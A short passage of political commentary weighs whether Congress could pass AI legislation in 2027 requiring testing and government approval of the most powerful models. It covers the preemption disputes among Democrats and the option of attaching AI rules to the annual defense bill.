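Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act and requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thinks the scale of the defeat could make Trump willing to sign it. That seems optimistic, given what Trump said after the election. Democrats also have to agree on preemption, which divided Trahan from party colleagues in June. But Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the party can't wait until 2028, when Americans elect Trump's successor.

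A bill with a realistic chance would cover only the few largest developers and combine audits with narrow preemption, which would give Trump part of what his framework asked for. Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill that has to pass, such as the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him within ten days with the support of most Republican senators. A defense bill would be a natural place for CAISI's budget, model testing and incident reporting, but a capital gains tax would be very hard to pass that way.
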